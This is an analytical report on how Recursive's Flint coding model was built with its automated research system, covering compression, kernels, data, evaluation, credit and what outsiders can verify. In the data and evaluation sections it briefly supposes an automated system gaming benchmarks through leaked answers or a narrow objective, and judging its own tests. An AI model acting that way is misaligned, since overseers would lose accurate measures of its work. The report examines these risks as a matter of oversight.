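Quantization-aware training is the usual repair method and Recursive's baseline. The training software keeps a high-precision copy of the weights but rounds them to 4-bit values whenever it runs the model. It measures the rounded model's errors and adjusts the high-precision copy to reduce them. After many steps, the weights reach values that still work well after rounding.

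The Eureka Machine added a distillation stage, in which the 4-bit version of Flint (the student) learned to reproduce the outputs of the original 16-bit version (the teacher). In ordinary training, a model learns only from the token that came next in the text. A teacher provides a probability for every possible token, so the student gets much more information from each position.

Recursive hasn't published the formula it used. A standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

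D = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v, q(v) is the student's probability for it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose that the teacher gives 60% to "return", 30% to "yield" and 10% to a third token, and that rounding has changed the student's values to 45%, 45% and 10%. The divergence is then about 0.051. Training reduces it towards zero, which it reaches only when the two sets of probabilities match. If the text happened to continue with "return", ordinary training would simply push the probability of "return" up, even beyond the teacher's 60%.

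Recursive writes that the quantized model trained on "its own pre-sampled responses", which means that the 4-bit student wrote answers and the 16-bit teacher then supplied the probabilities it would have given at each point. In use, a model continues from its own earlier output, including any small mistakes. Training on the student's own responses therefore has an advantage over training on text by other authors, because those responses contain the mistakes the student tends to make after compression, and it can learn from the teacher's probabilities how to continue from them.

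The process is offline because it samples the responses before training. Long answers are slow to generate, so a system that had to produce new ones at every training step would spend much of its time waiting. The stored answers become outdated as the student changes, but this is probably a small problem here, since the student starts close to the teacher and needs only modest corrections.

The prompts came from a coreset, a small subset of data chosen to stand in for a much larger set. Recursive calls it "self-discovered" but doesn't give its size or explain how the system selected it. Selection is especially important for a mixture of experts because each token trains only the experts it passes through, so a narrow set of prompts could leave many experts with almost no tokens. The developers of the compressed DeepSeek model had a similar problem when they used a few hundred text samples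 to set its scales, and they needed a fallback rule for experts that received no tokens.

According to Recursive, the new stage nearly halved the number of training steps compared with the baseline. The reduction in computing is probably smaller, because distillation adds a forward calculation by the teacher to each step. An ordinary step consists of a forward calculation through the model and a backward calculation that takes about twice as long, so the teacher's calculation increases the computing per step by about a third. Half as many steps would then need about two-thirds of the computing, plus the computing needed to generate the responses.

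Recursive says the compressed model scores within 0.7 points of the 16-bit original on its benchmarks, but it is unclear whether 0.7 is the average difference or the largest one. The gap for the original Flint was larger in the company's later test of Flint 1.1, which Local Model Watch describes. Each model attempted 200 tasks once in each of six harness set-ups, including Claude Code, Cline and Codex. With simulated 4-bit weights, the original Flint's average success rate fell by 3.4 points, from 81.6% to 78.2%, while Flint 1.1's fell by 1.2 points, from 92.0% to 90.8%.

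Both results for the original Flint can be correct. The later test used different tasks and harnesses, and Recursive may have applied plain rounding to the old model without the distillation stage. With 1,200 attempts per model, chance alone could also explain a point or two. Still, a loss of 3.4 points is hard to call almost none, and it suggests that the 0.7 figure is more reliable for the benchmarks Recursive chose than for coding agents in general.

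Recursive credits the Eureka Machine most clearly at this step, saying it was responsible for the 4-bit output layer, the added distillation stage and the search for compression recipes. Using the original model to teach its compressed version was already an established technique, so the system's contribution was to combine and tune known methods for Flint. Recursive doesn't say who built the baseline, how much accuracy the system was allowed to lose or whether a researcher approved the final recipe.

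### Kernels for Apple and Nvidia chips

Once the weights were compressed, the remaining task was to bring the model's speed closer to the memory limit. Recursive says the Eureka Machine wrote specialised kernels for multiplication by low-bit weights, the expert layers, attention and prompt processing.

A kernel for low-bit weights reads the packed 4-bit values, applies the scales and multiplies in one operation. Engineers call this fusion. If a separate kernel unpacked the weights first and wrote them back to memory at 16 bits, the chip would move several times as much data and lose the benefit of compression.

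Prompt processing needs different kernels from decoding because the chip handles many tokens at once. If the router spread tokens evenly across experts, a 200-token prompt would use about 99% of the experts in each layer. The chip therefore reads almost the whole model, but it can use each weight for several tokens, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

For Apple's M4 and M5 chips, the system went much further and produced what Recursive calls a "Metal megakernel". Metal is Apple's programming interface for its graphics chips. An ordinary program runs many kernels in sequence for each token, with a short delay between them. The megakernel is a single kernel that does the entire calculation, from the incoming token through all the layers to the scores for the next token.

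The delays matter because Flint's calculations are short. If each of the 49 layers needed ten kernels and each kernel took three microseconds to start, the delays would add about 1.5 milliseconds per token and lower the limit from 194 tokens a second to about 151. The same delay would hardly be noticeable on a dense model that takes 55 milliseconds to read its weights for each token.

A megakernel can also start reading the weights for the next operation while the current one finishes. This works for the attention layers, whose weights are always needed. It works less well for the routed experts, because the program can't start fetching their weights until the router has selected which six to use. Without the stopping points between kernels, the program also has to coordinate thousands of parallel calculations itself, and a mistake can produce wrong results that appear only occasionally.

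The system could plausibly write such code, since its largest gains in the June kernel tests were on kernels that combine several operations. But those tests used an Nvidia data-centre chip, and Apple's chips have a different design and programming language.

Nvidia's benchmark treats it as a hack when a kernel calculates at lower precision than the problem requires. Flint's compression lowered precision on purpose, so testing a single kernel could not show how much error was acceptable. That depended on whether the final weights and kernels together kept the model's scores on coding tasks. Recursive reports the compressed model's scores but does not describe how it checked the kernels.

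### Nvidia's figure for the RTX Spark

Flint's other main target was the RTX Spark, Nvidia's platform for Windows laptops. As Rastogi (2026) explains in the Nvidia blog post *Thin, Light and Built for Everything*, the platform combines a graphics chip and an ordinary processor in one package, with up to 128 gigabytes of shared memory. It can do up to a million billion 4-bit operations a second, so it is well suited to weights in NVFP4.

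Constantin reports that, according to a separate Nvidia blog post, the system's custom kernels sped up Flint on RTX Spark machines by 55%, which cuts the time per token by about 35%. The model itself was unchanged, so the figure separates the effect of the kernels from the gains in architecture and compression. The size of the speedup depends on the code Nvidia used for comparison, though, since a slow starting point makes any improvement look larger. Nvidia also has reason to welcome a high number because it makes the chip and has invested in Recursive.

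According to 杨, Recursive's own result for the RTX Spark is 155.82 tokens a second. If that is the speed after the 55% improvement, the earlier code ran at about 100. But HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA* (2026), a Hungarian report on the company's presentation at its Berlin conference, gives Flint's speed as 220 tokens a second, which would put the earlier code at about 142. It doesn't specify the machine or the settings.

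At 1.41 gigabytes per token, generating 220 tokens a second would require reading about 309 gigabytes a second, more than an M4 Pro can supply. A chip with faster memory could reach that speed. Another possibility is speculative decoding, in which a small predictor drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, so the chip reads the shared parts of the model once for several tokens. For the compressed Ling model, olka-fi reports an average of 2.70 tokens per step with this method.

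Flint would speed up by much less than 2.70 times, because different tokens use different experts. Checking four tokens at once would involve about 23 of the 256 experts in each layer instead of six, roughly doubling the data needed per step. An average of 2.70 tokens per step would then make the model about a third faster and raise the limit on an M4 Pro to around 260 tokens a second. Recursive doesn't mention speculative decoding in its launch post, and the speeds it reports don't require it.

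Recursive says the Eureka Machine did the kernel search and wrote the resulting code, as it did for compression. Recursive doesn't say who chose the Apple and Nvidia chips as targets. That choice depended on which laptops programmers own and which companies Recursive wanted to work with, and it shaped the work because each chip needed its own kernels.

### How the three steps affect one another

Recursive presents Flint's speed as an example of how the system's improvements "build on one another", and the arithmetic supports this. Storing the output layer at 4.5 bits instead of 16 would raise the speed limit by 26% in a model with 3 billion active parameters, but by 31% in one with 2.5 billion. The kernels also became more important after compression, because work that takes 2.5 milliseconds makes up about 12% of the time per token with 16-bit weights and about 32% with 4.5-bit weights.

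These effects would occur whoever did the work. They would be stronger evidence of the Eureka Machine's abilities if the system had anticipated the later steps during the architecture search, because the best architecture depends on those steps. Cutting the active parameters from 3 billion to 2.5 billion raises the speed limit by 20% with a 4-bit output layer, but by only 15% with a 16-bit one. In that case, a slightly larger model might have been the better choice. Recursive hasn't said what precision the system assumed when it compared the candidates.

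## Data, training and evaluation, and what people did

Flint's speed comes from its architecture, compression and kernels, but its coding skill comes mostly from its data and training. Recursive credits the Eureka Machine with contributions here too, ranging "from data, optimizers, and training recipes to infrastructure and inference performance", and says the final model combines discoveries from several of these areas. But the launch post doesn't describe any of the discoveries in data, training or infrastructure.

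### Data

The launch post doesn't name the sources of Flint's training data, explain how Recursive filtered them or give the number of tokens. 机器之心's *田渊栋新公司首个模型亮相！AI全程参与、不到4个月从零造* (2026), a Chinese report that follows the post closely, adds none of these details. 杨 gives many other figures for the model but also omits these details.

A system's contribution to data could therefore be small, such as writing a better program for removing duplicate files, or large, such as generating millions of new programming exercises.

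An automated loop can compare data mixtures by training small models, but the search is slow. Suppose each trial trains a model with 200 million active parameters on 20 billion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token, so a trial needs 2.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations. A chip that does 250 trillion useful calculations a second, roughly a quarter of an H100's rated peak, would take about 27 hours. In a day, a thousand of these chips could finish 900 such trials, or up to 288,000 of the five-minute trials in the NanoChat test.

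With ten data sources and shares that vary in steps of 5%, there are about 10 million possible mixtures. Testing them all at 900 a day would take 30 years. Researchers usually try a few hundred, fit a formula that predicts the loss from the shares, and then test the mixtures with the lowest predicted loss. A system could automate all of this once someone had decided which sources to consider and what the small models should be good at.

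The choice of measure can also bias the search. A system that ranks data by scores on public coding benchmarks will favour data that resembles the benchmark tasks or, at worst, contains the answers. The tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, one of Recursive's benchmarks, come from public software projects whose later versions include the solutions. Developers normally try to remove such material before training, but the launch post doesn't cover this step. Removal matters more when a program selects the data, because the program may use leaked answers without anyone intending it to.

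### Optimizers and training recipes

The word "optimizers" is just as broad. The standard optimizer AdamW changes each weight w at every step according to a rule that, in simplified form, is

w ← w − η × (m / √v + λw),

where m is a running average of the weight's recent error signals, v is a running average of their squares, η is the learning rate and λ is a number that pulls weights towards zero. A system could improve training by finding a better value for η, which is routine tuning, or by replacing the rule itself, which is research. Recursive's wording covers both.

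The June tests make either kind of contribution plausible, because the system's best NanoChat solutions included changes to the optimizer. But those models trained for five minutes, and a learning rate that works well in a short run can make a long one unstable. A full-size run is too expensive to repeat many times. The launch post doesn't identify who decided that the evidence from small runs was good enough to start Flint's main run.

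It also doesn't describe mid-training or mention reinforcement learning, though Flint very probably had some of the latter. Many reinforcement learning methods have the model attempt each task several times, then reinforce the attempts that did better than average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that task. With eight attempts, a task the model solves half the time gives a useful comparison in 99% of cases, but a task it solves 2% of the time does so in only 15%.

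An automated system could continually measure these success rates and replace tasks that had become too easy. Deciding what to reward is harder to automate. A repair can pass every software test and earn a reward but leave the code difficult to maintain, which the score won't reflect.

### Infrastructure, computing and cost

Infrastructure includes the software that spreads training across many chips, feeds them data and restarts the run after a failure. The system can measure much of this work quickly and reliably by the number of tokens processed per second. If a change lets training use 30% of a chip's peak speed instead of 25%, the same run finishes in five-sixths of the time. Because such gains are easy to measure, the system's success with kernels makes its claimed role in infrastructure easier to believe than its claimed role in data, though the launch post gives no example of either.

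Recursive doesn't give the training hardware or the cost in the post. The table gives rough estimates for 2.5 billion active parameters and three possible token counts, using the same rule as for the small data trials, six calculations per active parameter for each token. It assumes 1,000 chips with the same useful speed as in the data example, at $3 per chip per hour. The middle row uses the 18 trillion tokens of the much larger Marin run.

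| Training tokens | Chip-hours | Days on 1,000 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 83,000 | 3.5 | $250,000 |
| 18 trillion | 300,000 | 12.5 | $900,000 |
| 36 trillion | 600,000 | 25 | $1.8 million |

Flint's real figures may be well outside this range, but by this estimate, one pretraining run could have taken a small part of the four months. The middle figure is about 0.2% of the $410 million that Recursive committed to Amazon's cloud, so the company could have used far more computing for the Eureka Machine's experiments than for training Flint. If so, we would learn more about the system from the total cost than from the cost of the final run, since a search that needed a hundred times as much computing as Flint's training would be a different achievement from one that needed half as much.

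### Evaluation

Recursive doesn't list evaluation among the areas the Eureka Machine contributed to. It says the system's discoveries helped the team reach leading results on "our target benchmarks", which suggests the company chose at least some of the tests as goals. The launch post doesn't identify who chose the benchmarks or who ran the final tests.

The post gives more detail about the tests themselves. Recursive's headline score is the model's average score across six benchmarks. In SWE-Bench Pro v2 and SWE-Bench Verified, the model fixes bugs in existing software projects. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, it completes tasks through a command line, and in LiveCodeBench v6, it solves shorter programming problems. IFBench and IFEval test whether it follows precise instructions, such as a limit on the length of an answer.

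The six benchmarks count equally toward the average, so the two instruction-following tests make up a third of it. A change that gained three points on IFEval and lost two on SWE-Bench Pro v2 would raise the average slightly, although many programmers would consider the model worse. An automated system that optimized only for this average would accept the change. Recursive hasn't said whether its system used the average as its objective.

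Recursive also had to choose how to measure speed. For its main comparison, it averaged the speed over a session of 128,000 tokens and left out the time spent reading the prompt. By the earlier estimate of memory use, the maximum speed on an M4 Pro averages about 84 tokens a second over such a session, compared with 194 at the start. Recursive's measure favours designs in which few layers look back over the whole text. That feature would matter much less in a measure based on short answers, and a search using such a measure could end with a different architecture.

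Two choices make the coding scores more credible. Recursive used the same sampling settings for every Flint test, including a limit of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so it could not tune them to each benchmark. The scores are also average success rates for single attempts. If a task counted as solved when any of five attempts worked, a task that the model solves 60% of the time would have a success rate of 99%.

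For the two SWE-Bench tests, Recursive used a public harness called mini-swe-agent and gave the model no internet access. Terminal-Bench did allow access, and applying the rule against looked-up solutions there takes judgement, because copying a posted answer has to be distinguished from ordinary programming work such as reading a manual online. A person, a separate program or the Eureka Machine itself could have made these decisions. The Eureka Machine would be the weakest choice, since it would be judging the work of a model it helped build.

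People can keep control of a project through evaluation even when a system does most of the experiments. They decide which of the system's ideas are kept if they choose the tests, hide some of them from the system and define what counts as cheating. A system that also chooses its own tests has much more freedom, and its errors are harder to catch. Recursive's list doesn't mention evaluation, which fits better with people having controlled it, but a short list in a launch post is weak evidence.

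### What people did

Recursive's staff made the clearest human contribution before the work on Flint, when they built the Eureka Machine. The company also had to decide what to use it for, and a coding model was one of many possible tests.

*田渊栋加盟RSI实验室* (2026), 虎嗅网's 7 June interview with co-founder Yuandong Tian, gives some of the likely reasoning. Tian thought that competition in AI coding was already close to saturation and that users now cared more about experience and price. Flint is free, and Recursive promotes its speed and privacy more than its ability, which fits that view. Tian also said that the company chose automated AI research over short-term commercial projects because general models could quickly replace what those projects produced. A small coding model therefore makes more sense as a trial of the research system than as the company's main business.

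虎嗅网 reports that Recursive had about 25 people and wanted to grow to 40. If all 25 had worked on Flint for four months, they would have put in 100 person-months, and a team of 40 would have put in 160. The real figure was probably lower, because some staff must have worked on the Eureka Machine or other projects. Still, a group of this size could do a great deal of conventional engineering, so the short schedule doesn't show by itself that the system did most of the work.

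The staff's skills matter as much as their number. Tian and Caiming Xiong concentrated on modelling, post-training and the software around AI agents, and Xiong also managed the engineering. These are the skills a team needs to train a coding model by ordinary means. The team lacked specialists for the June kernel tests, so the system probably supplied much of the expertise. In post-training, however, Recursive had experts who could have done the work themselves, so good results are weaker evidence of the system's ability.

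Tian said the company planned to gradually replace human research work with AI, which would begin with tedious, repetitive tasks and eventually form its own hypotheses, check them and do the work of a researcher. Tian rated the technology at level 1 or 2 on a scale where 10 was the goal. The rating was informal and came before Flint, and the system may have improved quickly over the summer. But a co-founder has little reason to understate the company's progress, so the rating suggests that people still did most of the research in early June.

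On supervision, Tian emphasised interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Tian saw it as a way to keep control over the direction of AI development and to judge a model before spending more computing on it. The launch post doesn't mention using interpretability on Flint. It also doesn't explain whether researchers approved each large experiment, reviewed the system's code before it ran or stepped in only when something went wrong. All of these arrangements would fit Recursive's description of a system that automates the full research loop, but they would involve very different amounts of human work.

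The post describes the decision to release the model as Recursive's own. The company chose the Apache 2.0 licence and would be responsible for a harmful or faulty release, whatever the system had recommended.

The table sets out the roles that Recursive reports in the launch post, with Tian's June description of the staff where it helps.

| Stage | Eureka Machine's reported role | People's reported role | Detail in the launch post |
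|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | None | The company wanted a fast local coding model | The aim, but not how the company chose it |
| Architecture | Explored expert configurations and widths | "We" started the search for fewer active parameters | Starting and final sizes |
| Data | Contributed | Not specified | No sources, filters or token count |
| Optimizer and training recipe | Contributed | Not specified | No examples |
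| Post-training | Not listed separately | A speciality of Tian and Xiong in June | No tasks or rewards |
| Infrastructure | Contributed | Not specified | No training hardware or cost |
| Evaluation | None | The company refers to "our target benchmarks" | Benchmarks, harnesses and sampling settings |
| Compression | Searched for recipes and added distillation | Not specified | Main steps and loss of accuracy |
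| Kernels | Produced the specialised kernels | Not specified | Types of kernel and final speeds |
| Release | None | The company published the weights | Licence and supported software |

"None" means Recursive reports no role for the system at that stage. The system may still have had one, particularly in evaluation, because the research loop includes testing. People may also have worked on the stages marked "Not specified". Recursive had a reason to emphasise the system's work in a post about automated research, and routine human work such as fixing failed runs seldom appears in a product announcement.

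### Comparing the descriptions of the system's role

Recursive describes the relationship between the team and the system in two ways. It opens the launch post by saying that a "small team of people and agents" built Flint, which makes the agents members of the team. Later, it says the system's discoveries "helped our small team", which makes the system something the team used. 机器之心 divides the work more clearly in its account of the company's plans, saying that the small team built the model while the Eureka Machine generated and tested ideas.

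The word "agents" is also ambiguous. It may refer only to the agents inside the Eureka Machine, or it may include the ordinary coding assistants that engineers at most AI companies now use. If it includes them, part of the agents' contribution would be the same as at any other laboratory.

Press reports differ widely on how much of Flint the AI system built. *Recursive Flint Puts a Fast Agentic Coding Model on Developers’ Laptops* (Smith, 2026) uses the cautious phrase "Built with help from". The title of the 机器之心 report describes AI as taking part throughout the process. 杨 doesn't mention the automated system and credits the model to the company. Constantin uses "largely built by its own AI" in the headline but writes in the article that the system "helped build nearly every part".

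The stronger wording may have come from Recursive. Constantin links to a TechCrunch report of 21 October whose web address includes the words "it says was largely built by AI", which attributes the claim to the company. Recursive's staff may have made a stronger claim in conversation than in the launch post, or an editor may have shortened "helped develop nearly every part" in a way that strengthened it.

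These descriptions need different evidence:

| Description | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| "Built with help from" the system | At least one of its changes improved Flint |
| "Small team of people and agents" | Agents did some of the work, in any proportion |
| "Helped develop nearly every part" | The system made a useful contribution at almost every stage |
| "Largely built by AI" | The system did more than half of the work, by some stated measure |
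| The system automated most of the development | Most of the work went ahead without people doing it or directing each step |

The compression and kernel work is enough to support the first description, if Recursive's account is accurate. "Helped develop nearly every part" also depends on the contributions to data, training and infrastructure, for which the launch post gives no evidence beyond the company's own statements. That claim is still modest, and the June results make it believable.

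"Largely built by AI" is harder to assess because the answer depends on the measure. The system may have run nearly all the experiments while people made nearly all the important decisions. Measuring the effect on the finished model would be more useful, but the result still depends on the order in which contributions are counted. For example, a model might score 50 with standard methods, 70 with only the staff's improvements, 65 with only the system's, and 80 with both. The system's improvements add 10 of the 30 points if they are counted after the staff's, and 15 if they are counted first. The average is 12.5 points, or about 42% of the improvement.

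Recursive could make this kind of comparison at small scale by training one set of models with the system's changes and another without them. One result in the launch post comes close, where the number of training steps for compression fell by nearly half compared with the company's own baseline. The post has no such comparison for data or pretraining, which probably most affected how well Flint writes code.

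To show that the system automated most of the development, Recursive would also need a record of how often people rejected an idea, repaired the code, changed the objective or restarted a search. A system could supply most of the successful ideas but still need constant attention, or it could run for weeks without help on narrow problems that people had carefully prepared. The reported work on compression and kernels could fit either case.

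## What Recursive published and what it allows others to check

Recursive released the finished model and software to run it. These files let outsiders test many of the company's technical claims about Flint, but they contain little evidence of how people and the Eureka Machine divided the work.

### The releases

| Release | Contents | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Benchmark scores, test settings and a short account of the system's role | None given |
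| Weights and model card | The trained parameters and a technical description | Apache 2.0 |
| Quantized versions | Compressed weights for Nvidia and Apple hardware | Apache 2.0 for Flint's weights |
| rec | A small program that runs Flint on Apple's M4 Pro, M5 Pro and M5 Max chips | Not given in the launch post |
| Documentation | Setup instructions and examples | Not given in the launch post |

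The weights are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and rec is on the code-hosting site GitHub. Recursive's launch post lists six existing tools that work with Flint, including llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM, so users don't need the company's own software.

Other groups have started to release versions of Flint. According to Local Model Watch, ggml-org released conversions of the revised Flint 1.1 at three levels of precision on 3 December. They run only in builds of llama.cpp that support Flint's design. ggml-org made the files with its own automatic converter, so they contain no information about the compression recipe that the Eureka Machine found.

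杨 calls Flint an open-source model, but "open weights" is more accurate. The Apache licence requires anyone who redistributes the model to include the licence text and a notice of any changes they made. It doesn't require Recursive to publish the training data or training code.

Recursive doesn't appear to have published a technical report on Flint as of early December 2026. It mentions no training code, dataset, experiment logs or search history in the launch post's account of the work or list of downloads. Local Model Watch's summary of the Flint 1.1 model card doesn't mention any either. Some of this material could still be somewhere less prominent, such as a folder in one of the repositories.

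### What the weights can confirm

A file of weights lists the dimensions of every matrix in the model, so anyone who downloads it can check the architecture in a few minutes. The published figures already allow a rough check. The output layer has one row for each of the 150,144 tokens and about 0.3 billion parameters, so each row is about 2,000 numbers long. This length is the model's width, which is probably 2,048, a common choice because it is a power of two.

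An expert usually consists of three matrices that connect this width to a smaller inner width. With an inner width of 512, each expert has

3 × 2,048 × 512 = 3,145,728 parameters,

which matches the 3.15 million per expert that follows from Flint's total and active parameter counts. The published numbers are therefore consistent with one another, and the files would show whether these dimensions are right.

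The 4-bit output layer is just as easy to check in Recursive's own NVFP4 files. At a width of 2,048, the layer has about 307 million weights. These would take up 615 megabytes at 16 bits, but only 154 megabytes in NVFP4, plus 19 megabytes for the scales. The ggml-org conversions can't be used for this check because they are in a different format.

Testers can also compare the compressed model with the 16-bit original, but measuring a difference of 0.7 points takes many attempts. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks. If both versions solve about 75% of attempts and make five attempts at each task, the difference between their scores has a standard error of up to 1.2 points. Reducing that to 0.35 points, half of the 0.7-point difference, could take about 60 attempts per task with each version. Running both versions on the same text and comparing the probabilities they assign to each next token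 would take less compute, but small differences in probability don't convert directly into benchmark points.

The weights can provide some evidence about the claim that Recursive built Flint from scratch. A model that starts as a copy of another normally keeps traces of it, such as matching dimensions and weights that correlate layer by layer. Researchers can compare Flint with earlier open models, and finding no such traces would make a copied starting point unlikely. It wouldn't rule out training on text that another model wrote, because such training copies no weights.

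The Flint 1.1 model card gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, the latest date the model's training data are meant to cover. Users can test this by asking the model about events from that month. If the cutoff is correct, Recursive was still adding data in June or later, which fits a project that began around then. But the company may have added the newest data late in training or only for version 1.1, so the cutoff doesn't show when work on Flint started.

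### What the engine can confirm

The source code of rec should show whether Recursive's "megakernel" does the whole calculation for a token in one kernel. Testers can also check this without reading the code, by using a profiling tool to count the kernels started for each token during decoding. The count should be close to one, whereas an ordinary program that used ten kernels per layer would start about 490.

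Comparing rec with llama.cpp on the same laptop would show how much faster Recursive's software is, but not how much of the gain comes from better kernels. With the 4-bit ggml-org conversion, llama.cpp may have to read about 2.2 gigabytes per token, compared with 1.41 for rec. That difference alone could make rec up to 56% faster, even if the kernels were equally good. A fair test of the kernels would run the same compressed weights in both programs.

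The Nvidia work is harder to check. Recursive describes rec as optimized for Apple chips and doesn't say in the launch post where to find the RTX Spark kernels, although 杨 also mentions tools for Nvidia hardware. To reproduce the 55% speedup that Constantin reports from Nvidia, a tester would need the new kernels, the older code Nvidia compared them with, and the settings for both.

Readers can't tell from this code who came up with the ideas in it. Even if a kernel's comments read like a language model wrote them, an engineer could have designed the kernel and asked a coding assistant to write it.

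### Which files would test the claims about the process

| Claim about Flint's development | Records that would test it | Offered in the launch post? |
|---|---|---|
| The system explored designs starting from one with 35 billion parameters | List of trial models, their losses and the fitted projection | No |
| Distillation nearly halved the number of training steps | Training curves for both compression methods | No |
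| The system found its own coreset of prompts | The prompts and the code that selected them | No |
| The system contributed to data, optimizers and training recipes | Data description, training code and results of trial runs | No |
| The system produced the kernels | Kernel code, its dated history and the instructions the system received | Code for Apple chips only |
| The project took less than four months | Dated records from the first experiment to the final weights | No |

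Outsiders could partly test the second claim by compressing the original weights with and without distillation. If distillation cut the number of steps by about half, Recursive's result would be more credible. Failing to reproduce the reduction would be weak evidence against it, because the testers would have to guess the prompts and settings. The experiment also would not show who proposed the method.

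### Records that would show who had the ideas

**Experiment logs** would be the most useful. For each trial, a good log would include the time, the full proposal, the instructions and earlier results the system had when it wrote the proposal, the code change, the score, and who or what decided on the next step. A reader could then find where the 4-bit output layer first appeared. If an engineer had told the system to look for savings in that layer, the engineer would deserve part of the credit. If the system had proposed the change after calculating how much data the chip reads for each token, the case for crediting the system would be much stronger.

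**The code history** would be less reliable. Programmers usually keep code in a system called Git, which records the date and author of every change. But an agent's code may appear under an engineer's name, either because the agent used the engineer's account or because the engineer committed the code. Developers can also combine months of changes into one before publishing, which removes the record of the order in which ideas appeared. Recursive doesn't say in the launch post whether the public copy of rec includes its development history.

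**Rejected proposals** would show how much the results depended on human selection. Suppose that 20 of the system's ideas ended up in Flint. The system's own judgement would have been good if it had proposed only 25, but if researchers had picked the best 20 from 2,000, they would have done an important part of the work. The record would also have to separate ideas that people rejected from ideas that failed the system's own tests, because the Eureka Machine is supposed to discard failures itself.

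**A comparison without the system** would measure how much difference the system made. Recursive could hardly repeat the whole project with a second team, but it could repeat one step, such as compression. Engineers with ordinary coding assistants would get the same starting model, computing budget and deadline as the Eureka Machine, and each side would repeat the task several times to allow for luck. For the architecture search, the comparison should include a simple program that tries random combinations of expert counts and widths. These are only a few numbers, so the program might do nearly as well as the Eureka Machine.

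Comparisons of this kind are feasible on small problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open research question of how to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The team found that the agents outperformed human researchers, and it released its code. Recursive's compression step would suit a similar test because it has a fixed starting point and a measurable result.

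### How Marin documents its data

Marin, the openly documented language model project, shows what developers can release about their data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes Datakit, the software the Marin team uses to turn public datasets into a training mixture. For its latest large run, the team started with 152 datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens.

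The team published a registry of these sources, the code that processes them, and the results of the small training runs it used to choose the mixture. Each registry entry records where a dataset came from and as much version information as the team could get, usually an exact version on Hugging Face. The team also lists licences and token counts. It uses only datasets whose creators offer broadly permissive terms or explicitly allow model training.

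The code first removes duplicates across all the sources, which eliminated 2.33 billion documents containing 2.13 trillion tokens. It then removes any document that shares 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, which eliminated another 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the original total. Held warns that even the part of a dataset labelled for training may contain a benchmark's test questions.

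Anyone can read this rule and criticize it. For example, it would miss a reworded benchmark solution or a program with renamed variables. Outsiders have no such rule to examine for Flint.

To choose the mixture, Datakit sorts the remaining documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, making 200 groups. The Marin team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these groups, then fitted a formula that predicts benchmark scores from the mixture. With only about five models per group, the predictions could be quite uncertain for groups that have little effect on the scores.

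Because the runs are public, outsiders can fit a different formula to them and see whether it recommends a similar mixture. They can also compare the recommended mixture with the one used in the final run. If the two differ, either the team imposed a constraint or someone adjusted the result by hand. A similar release for Flint would show how closely the final data followed the system's experiments and how often people overruled them.

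A table of 1,000 runs still wouldn't settle every question of credit, such as who thought of dividing the data into topics and quality bands, a decision that shaped every later experiment. Readers would need the code history and the team's discussions to answer that.

Held acknowledges that Marin's release also has a limit, because outsiders can follow the same procedure but can't reproduce exactly the same data. The team doesn't republish other people's datasets, so that their creators keep control and receive credit. If a creator deletes a file, Datakit can no longer download it. One source, a large collection of code called Stack v3, regularly removes material when programmers opt out.

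### Why Recursive might keep its records private

In its account of Flint's development, Recursive doesn't explain why it left these records out. It released artifacts from its June benchmark runs, so it has no general policy against publishing such material.

Competition is the most likely reason. Recursive describes its aim as "a research process that improves with each model it produces", which suggests that the Eureka Machine is worth more to the company than Flint. Competitors could learn much more from detailed logs than from the weights of a small coding model. They could see which ideas worked and, perhaps more usefully, which expensive experiments to skip. They could also train their own research agents on the system's proposals and results.

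Publishing a full list of data sources could also raise legal problems, because copyright holders could look for their work and object to its use. Marin reduces this risk by choosing datasets with suitable terms, but Recursive hasn't described its own rules for choosing data. Logs might contain confidential details about Nvidia's hardware or the company's computing contract with Amazon.

These reasons apply to some records more than others. A table with the mixtures and final scores of 1,000 small runs would take up only a few megabytes, and Recursive could replace the names of its sources with codes. It could also publish the number of experiments at each stage, the number of times people intervened and the share of proposals they rejected, without revealing any ideas. If those figures seemed too sensitive, it could let an outside auditor read the logs and publish only the totals.

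## Tests of the finished model

In Recursive's own tests, Flint did better than similar models on coding tasks. Outsiders have published only a few figures, which suggest that Flint is fast for a model of its ability but don't show a clear lead in quality.

### Coding scores

The original Flint solved 89.7% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro v2, according to 杨. In Recursive's charts, as 杨 describes them, Flint beat nearly all the rivals that run on the same hardware, including Qwen 3.5, Qwen 3.6 and Laguna, and had the highest score of all on IFBench. On some tests it also beat the dense models Qwen 3.8 and Gemma 4.

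Recursive claims first place only among mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, and says that Flint "rivals" dense models with 25 to 40 billion. The distinction matters to users because a laptop that can hold Flint can also hold a strong dense model. A dense model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per weight, compared with Flint's 22, so the main reason to prefer Flint is speed.

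Local Model Watch lists Recursive's scores for the revised version, Flint 1.1, on four of the six launch benchmarks (all but IFBench and LiveCodeBench v6) and on two new ones.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Flint 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro v2 | Fix problems in existing software projects | 91.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix problems from an older set of projects | 76.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks through a command line | 64.5% |
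| IFEval | Follow exact instructions about an answer's form | 96.2% |
| MCP-Atlas | Choose and use outside tools | 66.8% |
| WideSearch | Collect many facts from the web | 66.6% |

The MCP-Atlas score covers 407 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, because Recursive left out 93 that it considered broken.

Recursive's launch tests allowed up to five hours for each agentic task, which is longer than most programmers would wait for a laptop to fix a bug. The scores therefore don't show what Flint can solve quickly.

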